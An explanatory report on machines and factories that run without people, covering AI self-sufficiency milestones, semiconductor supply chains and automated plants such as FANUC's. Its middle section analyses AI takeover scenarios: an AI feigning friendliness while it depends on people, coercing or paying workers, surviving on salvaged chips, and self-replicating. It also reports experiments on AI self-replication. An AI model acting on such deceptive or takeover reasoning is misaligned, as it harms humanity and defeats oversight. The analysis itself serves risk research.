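# Robots and factories that run without people: dual use, self-sufficiency and the risk of lost human control

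## What it means for machines to run without people

Machines that run without people range from a household vacuum cleaner that recharges itself to a factory that works through the night with nobody on the floor. All of them still need people for something, whether fuel, repairs, spare parts or building the next machine. Some researchers consider this dependence a safeguard, because an artificial intelligence (AI) system that cannot keep going without human workers has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, names two developments that would end the dependence: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that carry out every step of the supply chain for computing, from the mine to the finished chip. Mohseni also points out that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, other people would be bargaining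 with those who control it. If the machines needed nobody, their owners could do without workers and suppliers too.

The phrase "without people" covers at least five separate abilities, and a machine can have one of them while lacking the rest.

### Five kinds of independence

Unattended operation means running for a stated time with no person present, while people still supply, repair and supervise the machines. The test is whether the machine runs overnight. According to TWI, a British engineering research organisation, manufacturers began by loading machines at the end of the day shift and leaving them to finish, and later fed them automatically so that they could run continuously. EY, a consultancy, says the production lines of a dark factory (a factory, or part of one, that runs with no workers on the floor) can run unattended "for a specified time", while people still oversee the work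 and handle exceptions. *Barely There*, a trade-press article in Machine Design, describes Athena 3D, a 3D-printing company where software starts the next print job and the technicians have moved to quality control and maintenance.

Energy autonomy is a machine's ability to obtain its own energy without a person refuelling or recharging it. A robot on a power cable does not qualify, according to *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of the robotics textbook *Understanding Intelligence*. A mobile robot can qualify in two main ways, both of which appear in *Rearranging the Environment to Maximize Energy with a Robotic Circuit Drawing* (2021). It can drive to a charging station, or it can harvest energy from its surroundings, usually with solar panels, which are cheap and light but inefficient and limited to certain environments. Raja and Scholz (2012), in *Dynamic Power Distribution and Energy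 Management in a Reconfigurable Multi-Robotic Organism*, treat charging stations as part of a robot's environment, along with the obstacles on the way and the other robots competing for power. On that reading, a robot that finds its own socket is energy autonomous even though people run the grid that supplies it. A stricter reading would also take into account the people who run the power station.

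Charging also takes time away from work. The textbook's example is a robot that collects soda cans and cannot collect while it charges. If it stays at the station too long, so many cans pile up that it can never clear them, which the chapter calls an irrecoverable deficit. Suppose 20 cans appear every hour and the robot collects 30 an hour when it works. It falls further behind each day if it spends more than a third of its time charging.

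Self-maintenance is the ability of a machine system to find and repair its own faults, including replacing worn parts. Nearly every machine in use today depends on a technician for this. The *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) reports that soft modular robots that can repair themselves usually consist of redundant modules. Redundancy postpones the need for outside help, since the spares eventually run out and somebody has to make more. According to *AutoFac The Perpetual Robot Machine* (2021), self-support is common in nature but missing from built machines in general. In a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the more everyday example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

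In 1961 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot that would pass all of these tests. In the textbook's retelling, his "Fungus Eater" works on a distant planet, where it collects uranium ore and feeds on a local fungus, with no humans nearby to change its batteries or repair it. Toda gave it legs or wheels, arms, sensors and a brain, but no way to build another Fungus Eater.

To keep running without people, machines would need self-replication, the ability of a machine system to build a working copy of itself. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) illustrates the logic, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, with a chain of robots. One robot assembles a second from a store of parts, its controller copies the program into the new body, and the second robot can then begin on a third. A factory that makes robots is self-replicating only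 if it can also make another factory. *Artificial life* (2021) uses the term "maker-replicators" for systems that copy themselves and also produce other goods. If people fill the parts store, the system still depends on them. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own needs that a replicator supplies.

### Self-sufficient AI

The most demanding test is whether the machines would keep going if everyone died. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post of January 5, as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term she thinks people have stretched too far to be useful. She defines a completely self-sufficient AI population as "a set of AI systems along with enabling physical infrastructure" in which the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even "if every human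 being suddenly dropped dead". The infrastructure includes the chips the AIs run on, the industry that produces and powers the chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. "Indefinitely" means until growth approaches hard physical limits.

To meet the definition, machines must be able to both survive and grow without people. A data centre whose robots could replace every failed part but never add a new building would not qualify, because it could survive but not grow. A robot that copies itself would not qualify either if its parts come from a store that people restock.

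Cotra stresses that the milestone depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do. AI systems might be able to run every power plant in the world through robots while the plants' owners still used human crews. If all humans then died, the AI systems might struggle to build and deploy the necessary robots before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that they might find a creative solution. She considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own operations as soon as AI can handle them. Anyone who expects them to automate more slowly will put the milestone later, even if they agree with her about how quickly AI will improve. Laboratory tests of an AI model therefore could not establish self-sufficiency without checks on who works in the mines, chip plants and power stations.

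In practice the threshold would be blurry. Cotra expects a period when people still do some tasks and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace. In the debate with Lee, she calls full self-sufficiency a fairly late milestone and suggests weaker ones that may matter more directly for policy, such as how many people a given AI population needs, and whether those people need specialist skills or could simply follow an AI's directions. Mohseni's model also treats independence as a matter of degree. In the model, θ is the fraction of an AI's productivity that would remain without the human labour, institutions and infrastructure that support it, from 0 (full dependence) to 1 (full independence).

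### The tests on four machines

The table applies the five tests to a robot vacuum that docks itself, a solar-powered space probe, a dark factory and a data centre (a building full of computers) with its own power plant. The answers describe typical machines of each kind.

| Machine | Does it run overnight? | Who refuels it? | Who comes when it breaks? | Who makes the next one? | Would it go on if everyone died? |
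|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Yes | It recharges itself, from a grid that people run | Its owner or a repair shop | A factory | Until the power failed |
| Space probe | Yes, for years | Nobody; it uses sunlight | Nobody; engineers can only send instructions by radio | Engineers on Earth | Until a vital part failed |
| Dark factory | Yes, for a stated time | People who run the grid | Technicians | Builders and equipment makers | Until it ran out of material, or a fault stopped it |
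| Data centre with a power plant | Yes, usually with staff on duty | Fuel suppliers, if the plant burns gas | Technicians | Builders and chip makers | Until it ran out of fuel, or a vital part failed |

The vacuum cleaner passes the energy test only on the generous reading, and even then not reliably. *Exploring home robot capabilities by medium fidelity prototyping* (2017) notes that robots with docking stations can become stranded and that replacing batteries takes human effort. The probe does better on energy than any of the others and may work for years without a visit. It can switch to a backup unit if its designers installed one, but it cannot make a new part or another probe.

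The data centre is the easiest of the four to overrate. A private power plant frees its owner from the electricity grid, which is valuable when grid connections are slow to arrive. But *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) lists four physical things that control over AI systems depends on: power, cooling, connectivity and operational control. The plant provides only power, and if it runs on gas, somebody still has to produce and deliver the gas. Solar panels and batteries would remove the need for fuel deliveries, but they would eventually wear out and need replacing.

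### Three common confusions

Whether machines can run without people depends on the whole industrial system, not on a single robot. A system can maintain itself even if no robot in it can repair itself. One robot could fit a new arm to another, using a part from an automated factory, much as a person with a broken leg relies on a surgeon. A very capable robot is also little evidence that the system around it can run without people. Lee argues that for many tasks a robot can do 99% of the work and a person has to be there for the remaining 1%. If that is true at a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, however good the robots are elsewhere. This is why Cotra's definition applies to a population of AI systems together with its industry, and never to one machine.

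The word "self-replication" covers two different processes, machines building machines and software copying itself. *From Text to Life* (2024) counts computer viruses as self-replicating systems. For AI, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica consists of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the application code and the software environment they run in. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, used a similar definition, which requires a separate running copy with the same functions on a device the system can already access. They instructed 32 AI systems to copy themselves, and 11 succeeded. The underlying models dated from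 2024 and early 2025, so the count is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

All of those copies ran on computers that people had built and were paying to power. Cotra suggests that a population of AI systems could grow for a while on its existing hardware by turning itself into smaller models or more efficient code. Once those savings ran out, making more copies would require mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, making chips from the wafers, and building new facilities and power sources for the chips. Hardware can also limit the spread of copies in the nearer term. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure to run at all. In this report, "self-replication" on its own means the physical kind, and "software self-replication" means the copying of code.

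A machine's ability to make its own decisions is also different from its ability to run without people supplying it, though the two are easy to confuse. Roboticists mostly mean the first when they call a machine autonomous. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive an environment and act in pursuit of objectives without direct outside guidance, and distinguishes it from automation, which reduces human involvement by any technical means. A welding robot on a production line can work all night while making few decisions of its own, because engineers have arranged the surrounding factory so that few surprises occur. A self-driving car makes decisions constantly but still needs people to service it. Researchers use the term loosely, and *Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) reports that some writers apply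 it even to a remotely controlled Mars explorer, which can supply much of its own energy but has almost no control over where it goes.

An AI agent could support itself financially and still depend on people. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible agent that earns its own income and buys its own computing. It would no longer need a human sponsor once its expected revenue at least covered its operating costs, but it would still need companies to sell it computing. If it ran on a single host, the company behind that host could switch it off however much money it had. Copies on several hosts would make it harder for any one company to stop, but people would still have to make and repair the hardware.

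*Embodied Cognitive Science* distinguishes between depending on an environment and depending on other agents. Every machine depends on its environment, and a solar-powered robot will always need light. A machine that needs a technician also depends on someone with their own intentions, who can refuse to come.

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both civilian ends and military or otherwise harmful ones. Machines that run without people are dual-use, since a driverless cart that carries parts across a dark factory can also carry ammunition.

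## Whether AI's need for human workers protects people

Writers who see AI's dependence on human workers as a safeguard rely on an argument with four steps:

1. AI systems need human labour to survive.
2. An AI with long-term goals will therefore not destroy the people it needs.
3. Automation removes the need.
4. So automation removes a restraint.

The argument concerns AI systems that pursue an outcome over many years. The outcome could be almost anything, and the system need not be conscious or hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that staying in operation and holding resources can help such a system achieve its objective, though whether it acts accordingly depends on the system and its constraints. If the system needs human workers to stay in operation, keeping them alive is useful too.

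### The people behind a working chip

An AI chip starts as quartz, which must be unusually pure and comes from specialised mines. Refiners turn it into silicon, and other firms slice the silicon into wafers, the thin discs on which chip makers etch circuits. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names two major wafer suppliers, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, and similarly few suppliers of high-purity gases and of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chip makers use to print a pattern. It cites the OECD's finding that making a chip can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Even a cheap chemical can hold up production if it has to be exceptionally pure and customers take a long time to approve a new supplier.

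Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. According to the pseudonymous blogger dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, each machine costs between $180 million and $380 million, and ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. *The Machine Behind AI*, a 2026 map of the supply chain from raw quartz to running computers, gives its highest risk scores to two of these suppliers, the German firms Carl Zeiss SMT and Trumpf, which make components for ASML's machines that nobody else can make.

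The machines go to chip plants, or fabs, and the most important fabs for AI belong to TSMC in Taiwan. An advanced fab costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build, according to dnhkng. It then needs millions of gallons of ultrapure water a day, steady power and constant deliveries of chemicals. The Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025) adds that TSMC gets diamond saws from Japan and sand from Brazil and North Carolina. Finished processors also need fast memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts into one unit. Three companies make the memory, but *The Machine Behind AI* says all three depend on TSMC's packaging, the same film from the Japanese firm Ajinomoto and ASML's machines. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the result as interdependence, in which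 no country or company is self-sufficient.

The last links are the data centre and the grid. Operators can install computers fairly quickly, but *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* notes that substations, cooling systems and permits take much longer. *The Machine Behind AI* puts the wait for a new transformer at 128 to 144 weeks. People run most power stations and repair the lines.

Chips wear out, so an AI population could not run indefinitely on the ones it had. AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, estimates that a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) lasts about five to seven years. An operator with six million GPUs of evenly spread ages, each lasting six years, would have to replace a million a year to keep the same number running.

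Nobody has a good count of the workers in this chain. In the June 2026 debate, Cotra says she does not know the number but guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee does not dispute it. She would like someone to map the whole chain and record what people and robots do at each stage, how many power plants and machines an AI population of millions needs, and how many humans "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs", then track that last number over time. *The Machine Behind AI* covers much of the same chain, but its main findings are about suppliers, delays and finance, and do not include a headcount. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *What’s behind the AI boom?* (2024) says there are no exact numbers for the industry's global workforce but puts it in the millions.

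A rough calculation shows how quickly the total grows. If each of ASML's 5,000 suppliers had just 20 people doing work that ASML could not do without, that would be 100,000 people for the lithography machines alone, before anyone had made a chip. (The 20 is an assumption for illustration.)

Any count of the workers AI needs also depends on where one draws the boundary of the AI supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. *The Silicon Leash* explains that a company that makes photoresist also sells to makers of cars, consumer electronics and medical devices. Without those customers, it might close the product line, because AI chips alone would not keep it in business. On this view, workers in a car factory also help to keep AI running.

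But that worker matters only because the photoresist company has to make a profit. An AI that controlled the company could run it at a loss. If an AI could direct the whole chain, it would therefore probably need far fewer people than sustain AI today. Cotra's guess is about the number who sustain AI today, but the argument about restraint depends on the smaller number.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

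Counting workers also leaves out what they know. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a specific machine needs to prevent a certain problem, and much of this is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that workers have not written down.

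*The Silicon Leash* offers some evidence that this knowledge matters. TSMC and Samsung buy the same ASML machines and have comparable research budgets, but the blog reports that in 2025 more than 90% of TSMC's chips at one advanced generation worked, against about 50% of Samsung's. It attributes the gap to experience that isn't in any database, such as knowing that one tool runs slightly hotter than its specification. That is one possible explanation, but differences in chip design or management could also contribute. Even at a 50% success rate, Samsung can make as many working chips as TSMC by using about 1.8 times as many wafers. That is a serious handicap for a company with a competitor, but an AI population with no competitors might accept it.

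According to the same blog, TSMC gave the American engineers for its Arizona fab 12 to 18 months of hands-on training in Taiwan. That is a long time, but far less than the decades Lee imagines in a thought experiment where the teachers are gone.

Cotra replies to Lee that AI companies will already have trained AI systems on these tasks, because automating a skilled worker's job is profitable. The training would use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a reward for those that work. She also argues that AI systems may become good enough learners that they don't need this training. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

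Lee doubts that the profits are as large as Cotra supposes. He expects that fabs have already automated most of their routine work and still need people because machines sometimes need fixing. Replacing those people would save their salaries but might not make the fab much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and Collier adds that the United States lacks trained people for new plants. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects that the hard part of building them abroad is transferring tacit knowledge. If so, that difficulty also gives companies a reason to spend money on getting the knowledge into machines.

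The incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain, where nobody would make a fortune by training a robot for one obscure step in producing one of several hundred chemicals. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots, which would handle the many small physical jobs as one language model now handles coding, conversation and essays. These robots would need skill as well as better hands. AI Impacts observes that most people have hands that can do everything hands do, yet still find particular skills hard to learn.

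### Whether an AI would spare the people it needs

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI looks at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". The AI Impacts post replies that both sides can lose a conflict. It calls killing everyone in something like today's society suicide for the AI, which would probably stop running too without operators at the power stations and engineers at the chip factories.

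The post then answers four objections. An AI might work out how to run the supply chain by itself, but unless it had tested its skills, it would be risking its future on them. It could test them first, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could enslave or persuade the people with the right skills, but it would need to control or persuade all of them, across many countries. Finally, an AI might not care about its own survival. AI Impacts accepts this but adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone.

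The answer about testing is persuasive for a secret project. *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that an AI would have to secretly replace the people who manage its computers and the energy grid, and that this would take long enough for other AI systems to appear, some of which might defend people. Alexey Turchin, in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, likewise expects that people would see an ordinary robot industry being built and could attack it before it was finished.

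Commercial automation may not look suspicious, however. If chip makers pay AI companies to automate their fabs, the AI systems will test their skills openly, with the owners' encouragement. Nobody could tell from a successful test whether the system would later turn on people. A reply to *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* argues more generally that an unfriendly AI would behave just like a friendly one while it depended on people, and would check at every step whether it had become self-sufficient enough to stop cooperating. Good behaviour while an AI depends on people is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

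The need for human workers also restrains an AI only if the AI understands its own situation. In replies to *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the LessWrong copy of the AI Impacts post (TAI stands for "transformative AI"), a commenter describes a system that is capable enough to cause a disaster but not to foresee its effects on itself. It takes over computers, communications and power, with dire results for people, and later finds that it needs maintenance and has no one to do it. The commenter compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war, and thinks it might happen sooner than other scenarios because it requires less capability from the AI.

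AI Impacts concedes that murder-suicide happens among humans and that an AI might do something similar. A person with a short-term or self-destructive aim could also direct an AI that has no long-term goals of its own. Needing human workers would not restrain that AI, and it would restrain the person only if they cared about the consequences.

### Taking power without killing anyone

An AI's need for human workers gives it a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Turchin likewise writes that an AI could rule without robots if it enslaved people, and that it would need an independent robot industry only if it wanted a world without people. One reply to the AI Impacts post suggests that the cheapest and quickest route to self-sufficiency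 would involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat human extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose real influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic way of getting it back, though they may be alive and prosperous. It could happen gradually, without any single disaster, as institutions hand more decisions to AI. Handing over decisions does not by itself disempower people, since they may keep the right to reverse it and the means to replace the system. The argument that AI's need for human workers protects people applies mainly to extinction. That need protects people much less from disempowerment, because obedient workers would satisfy it.

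*The Silicon Leash* argues that an AI could not get useful work by force, because nobody can extract tacit knowledge from people who refuse to cooperate. Even total surveillance would not reveal why an expert senses that something is wrong with a batch of chips. The blog concludes that an AI would need willing human partners for at least 10 to 20 years. If that is right, skilled workers would be in a strong position against an AI that used force, but an AI with money could offer them wages. Most employees do their jobs without examining who ultimately benefits, and an engineer might never learn that an AI controlled the company. The argument would also no longer hold once AI systems had learned the work from people who cooperated.

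### Living on what is left

Other critics doubt that an AI would destroy itself by killing everyone. In one thought experiment, everyone has died, and one AI with the abilities of a brilliant engineer runs on a chip wired to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots fetch another chip and panel to run a second copy of the AI. They build a third robot from scavenged parts, and the robots repair one another. They can take chips from every home, warehouse and data centre on Earth, so the AI has a huge stock to run on while it works out how to make more.

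The AI might not have to rebuild today's supply chain either, which companies designed to make chips cheaply in enormous numbers. Electron-beam lithography, which draws a circuit with a beam of electrons, is far slower than ASML's method but uses simpler machines. No company would fill warehouses with these machines to make up for their slowness, but an AI without competitors might. A reply to the AI Impacts post also says simpler manufacturing might be possible, and adds that an AI with enough automated industry might have years to learn how to repair and expand it.

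Sceptics argue that without human workers, an AI in a large data centre would lose power before its robots had built anything. Fuel deliveries would stop, faults would go unrepaired, and on the pessimistic view the grid would collapse within days. Others think some power plants could run unattended for weeks or months. Off-grid solar panels avoid the problem and last 25 years or more. Some of the sceptics agree that an AI with off-grid solar could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty.

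The remaining dispute is partly about how much computing a robot needs. A million salvaged chips could run a million robots if each needs one chip, but only 100 if each needs 10,000, which might be too few to restart an industry. The quality of the robots matters too, because a robot built from car parts will be less precise than the one that built it, and each generation may be worse than the last.

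The rebuilding also has to finish before the salvaged chips wear out. The AI would fail if GPUs last five to seven years, which is AI Impacts' figure, and restarting the fabs takes decades, as in Lee's thought experiment. But Lee imagined human workers restoring the existing fabs, and a simpler method might be quicker. The chips might also last longer if the AI ran them cool, kept them clean and left most of them in storage. Some people expect that chips treated this way would work for decades. Nobody has tested any of this, so both sides are relying on rough guesses about how long rebuilding would take and how long the chips would last.

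The possibility of salvage makes "suicide" too strong a word, but the plan is still unattractive. An AI would usually do better to wait while people build its robots and fabs, though it might accept much worse odds if it expected them to switch it off next month.

### How many people, and how replaceable

If sustaining AI takes 20 million people, or about one in every 400 alive, spread over many countries and industries, an AI could hardly persuade or coerce all of them without the rest of the world noticing. If it takes 2,000, or one in every four million, an AI could find them much more easily. Cotra therefore thinks it matters a great deal whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. She says that once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes important in AI takeover scenarios. AI Impacts' answer to the objection about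 slavery and persuasion relies on the workforce being large and scattered, so it would no longer hold.

How easily each person can be replaced matters as much as how many people an AI needs. A few refusals could stop an AI that depended on 1,000 engineers with knowledge nobody else had, but if anyone could do the 1,000 jobs, the AI could replace whoever refused. One of Cotra's weaker milestones is an AI population that a thousand unskilled people could sustain by wearing cameras on their heads and following the AI's instructions through earpieces.

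Lee agrees that something like this could come a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, provided the people were willing, though he hopes they would not be. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs are in so many places, such as remote mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces under buildings. He also points out that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use poor robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. Cotra says she means millions of robots, with people doing only the odd jobs. Lee still does not believe that a few thousand people could be enough.

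Even with Lee's numbers, workers would have less bargaining power after the milestone. The AI could still need tens of millions of them, but they would be following instructions through an earpiece, without needing to understand their machines. If they went on strike, the AI could train replacements in a day.

In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures dependence by how much output an industry would lose without its people. In every major industry today, she says, the loss would be 100%. A combine harvester multiplies what a farmer can do but brings in nothing if nobody is allowed to farm. She defines three stages, which can apply to the whole business of producing AI, from fabs to power plants:

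| Stage | Definition | What an AI would lose without people |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone can produce something | Most of its output |
| Parity | Removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the people | Possibly still a large share |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would raise output | Nothing |

Suppose that factories now make ten million AI chips a year, and that without people they would make 5% of that, or 500,000. If each chip lasts six years, the stock would shrink to three million and stay there. An AI population could then survive without people, but only on a much smaller scale, so it would still lose a great deal by killing them. Its reason to keep people alive would therefore weaken gradually between adequacy and supremacy.

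People might not notice the start of this process. Cotra notes that nobody would hand AI research over to machines that could only just manage it, so it would be hard to tell when machines first became able to do it. The same is probably true of fabs and power stations, whose owners have no reason to test running them without workers.

### When automation removes the need

Automating most of a job does not necessarily reduce the number of people an industry needs. Lee expects companies to keep people for the last 1% to 5% of each task and then expand. If fabs automate 99% of their labour and the industry grows a hundredfold, AI will still depend on as many fab workers as before. On this view, that dependence ends only when robots can do the remaining work too, so Lee closely watches the production of humanoid robots. Cotra agrees that automating the last tasks may require humanoids or something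 more exotic, but expects specialised machines to account for much of the reduction in human labour before then.

*Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, a summary of an interview with her, lists three feedback loops to watch, taken from the research organisation Forethought. AI systems could automate AI software research, then chip design and manufacturing, and then the whole physical supply chain down to raw materials. Automating research alone would leave people working in mines and power stations, but it could bring the later loops closer, since more capable AI systems might need less training to operate robots.

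If automation did extend to the supply of raw materials, it would end any restraint that came from an AI's need for human workers. That need would only have restrained an AI that had long-term goals, understood its dependence on people and had no easier way to secure a workforce. Automation would make little difference for an AI that could already control its workers or did not care about surviving, because its dependence had never protected people.

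Cotra says that work on making AI systems safe and controllable should not wait until they are self-sufficient, and she does not suggest relying on their need for human workers in the meantime. In her view, though, an AI that tried to take over while it still depended on people would have to take steps towards supplying itself, which people could watch for.

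## Factories with no workers on the floor

If automation is removing AI's need for human workers, the change should be easiest to see in factories that already try to run without them. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controllers, has been trying for decades. Jerry Perez, a manager at its American branch, told Machine Design that robots were making FANUC's robots, motors and controllers by 2001. He estimated that the groundwork began in the 1980s.

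### From raw metal to finished part

FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that has machined robot components since 2018. Work starts with raw metal parts lying at random in a bin. A robot picks them up one at a time with an electromagnet or a vacuum gripper, depending on the material, and changes its fingertips to suit the shape. If the robot couldn't pick parts from a jumbled bin, a person would have to lay out each one in a known position. People outside the plant still have to produce and deliver the metal.

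The part then goes to one of 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. A camera finds the part's position, and a robot places it in a jig (a holder that keeps it still for cutting) and takes it out afterwards. Engineers still have to write the program for each new part and choose the tools to cut it, but some of the manual set-up has been automated. According to FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, machines at its motor-parts plant now change the jaws that grip the metal in a lathe and top up the cutting fluid.

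Driverless carts carry the parts between stages. In finishing, a large robot holds the part and turns it while a small robot removes the sharp edges, so nobody has to clamp it into a jig. A conveyor takes the finished components to the robot factory next door.

Inspection is harder to automate. Robots feed parts to a machine that measures their dimensions, but FANUC lists visual inspection and the inspection of screws as problems it is still working on. Scratches are harder to check for than dimensions, which only have to fall within set limits, because a scratch can be anywhere on the part and scratches vary widely in appearance.

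The machines also have to cope with faults. If a camera fails to find a part, the Tsukuba system repeats the step without stopping the line. FANUC calls preventing minor stoppages the key to running the plant, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose each of the 13 cells has a minor stoppage every ten hours, repeating the step clears 95% of them, and a cell with an uncleared stoppage stands idle until a person arrives. By the end of a 60-hour weekend, three or four cells would be idle. After 30 days nearly all of them would be. To have only three or four idle after 30 days, the machines would have to clear about 99.6% of stoppages by themselves. (The rates are assumptions for illustration.)

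Assembling parts takes more people than cutting them. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, a list of the company's plants, robots do every step in making servo amplifiers, which power a robot's motors. But workers and collaborative robots (arms designed to work safely next to people) together assemble the spindles of one machine tool and the heavy parts of other products. About 80% of FANUC's assembly work was automated in 2017, according to Slashdot's *The Factory Where Robots Build Robots*, a summary of a Bloomberg article.

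### How long the machines run alone

The most widely repeated claim about FANUC is that its robots can build other robots for 30 days with nobody present. Machine Design gives this as "one estimate", along with an output of 50 robots a day. The 30-day figure matches the 720-hour unattended system described in *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008). Kusuda interviewed Tetsuro Mori, who created the system's material handling, and argues that other writers had credited the robots and overlooked the equipment that moves materials in and out.

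An unattended plant can run only until it uses up its parts or has nowhere to put its products. At 50 robots a day, a 30-day run would need parts for 1,500 robots and space to store the finished robots. The Bloomberg article describes FANUC's robots working in the dark and stopping only when storage space runs out.

FANUC describes its current plants more modestly, saying its machining cells can run unmanned for "long hours, including nights and weekends". A Businessweek article quoted on BLDGBLOG (2010) reported that a visitor might see four people on a factory floor the size of a football field. The 30-day figure may well be accurate for part of FANUC's production, but the main account of it comes from a man who helped build the system. A weekend is a safer estimate of what FANUC does routinely.

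Another Japanese plant, the machine-tool factory DS3, has a similar limit. Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) reports that it can run unmanned for up to 72 hours. To reach 72 hours, its owner also had to automate minor jobs such as supplying cutting oil and collecting metal chips, any of which could have required a worker on the floor.

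Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing runs around the clock, but with some people inside. *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) describes it from the company's figures. Machines place tiny components on circuit boards, robot arms move up to 40 boards at a time into test equipment, and another robot adds cushioning and steel plates. Other machines then fit the board into the phone, attach the back cover and check the result. Software adjusts the process as it runs, for example by changing the pump pressure when the weather makes the glue thicker. People load components into the first machines and move finished phones to the packaging equipment. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* adds that people supervise and maintain the machines, and New Atlas reports a few staff in a control room.

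Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, says the company has automated 100% of the "key processes" at this factory, while SlashGear reports a company figure of 81% for the whole production line. Both figures can be true, because Xiaomi decides which processes are key.

The claims about speed vary too. SlashGear calls the slogan of one phone per second an exaggeration. Xiaomi's stated capacity of 10 million phones a year equals about one every three seconds, the rate New Atlas gives, or one every 35 seconds on each of the 11 lines. Xiaomi has also said that assembling a phone from circuit board to finished product takes six seconds. That can hardly be the time one phone spends in the plant, given all the tests, and a phone every six seconds would be only about five million a year, half the stated capacity.

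### Why companies keep the last few workers

The trade magazine *Assembly* argues that the technology for a factory where no one touches the product often exists, but the business case does not, especially for assembly. In *Working Without Workers*, a news article about lights-out factories, Steve Ward of IBM recalls that in the 1980s he and other managers imagined assembling products such as computer printers without people. They found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money" and that they could spend it better elsewhere.

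Leaving machines unattended can also be expensive when something goes wrong. The same article quotes a Mr Sodhi on a company whose staff arrived one morning to find things all over the floor. He says that one night ruined the company's profit for the quarter, a loss far greater than the wages of a single night worker.

Tesla made the best-known retreat from heavy automation. It tried to automate much of the production of its Model 3 car, but in April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that excessive automation had been a mistake.

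FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes more than 20 years of work to automate a plant that makes metal cabinets for robot controllers. The first building, the company's first attempt at full automation, opened in 2000 and suffered from inefficient handling and minor stoppages. For the second building, in 2011, engineers changed the layout, added storage between machines so that one could keep working while another waited, and gave the robots cameras. The third, in 2016, had more automatic checks on bends and welds. In 2022 FANUC began running a rebuilt version of the first building, with wireless devices to avoid cable faults and machines that clean their own dies (the shaped tools that form the metal). The rebuilt building can produce 40% more than the third. The stated goal is still to run for long hours "with minimal staff", and each improvement required people to work out what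 had gone wrong and redesign the plant.

These companies kept people because removing them cost more than it saved. That could change if robots became cheap enough, and a buyer who cared less about cost, such as an arms maker in wartime, might remove its workers even now.

### Robots that build robots

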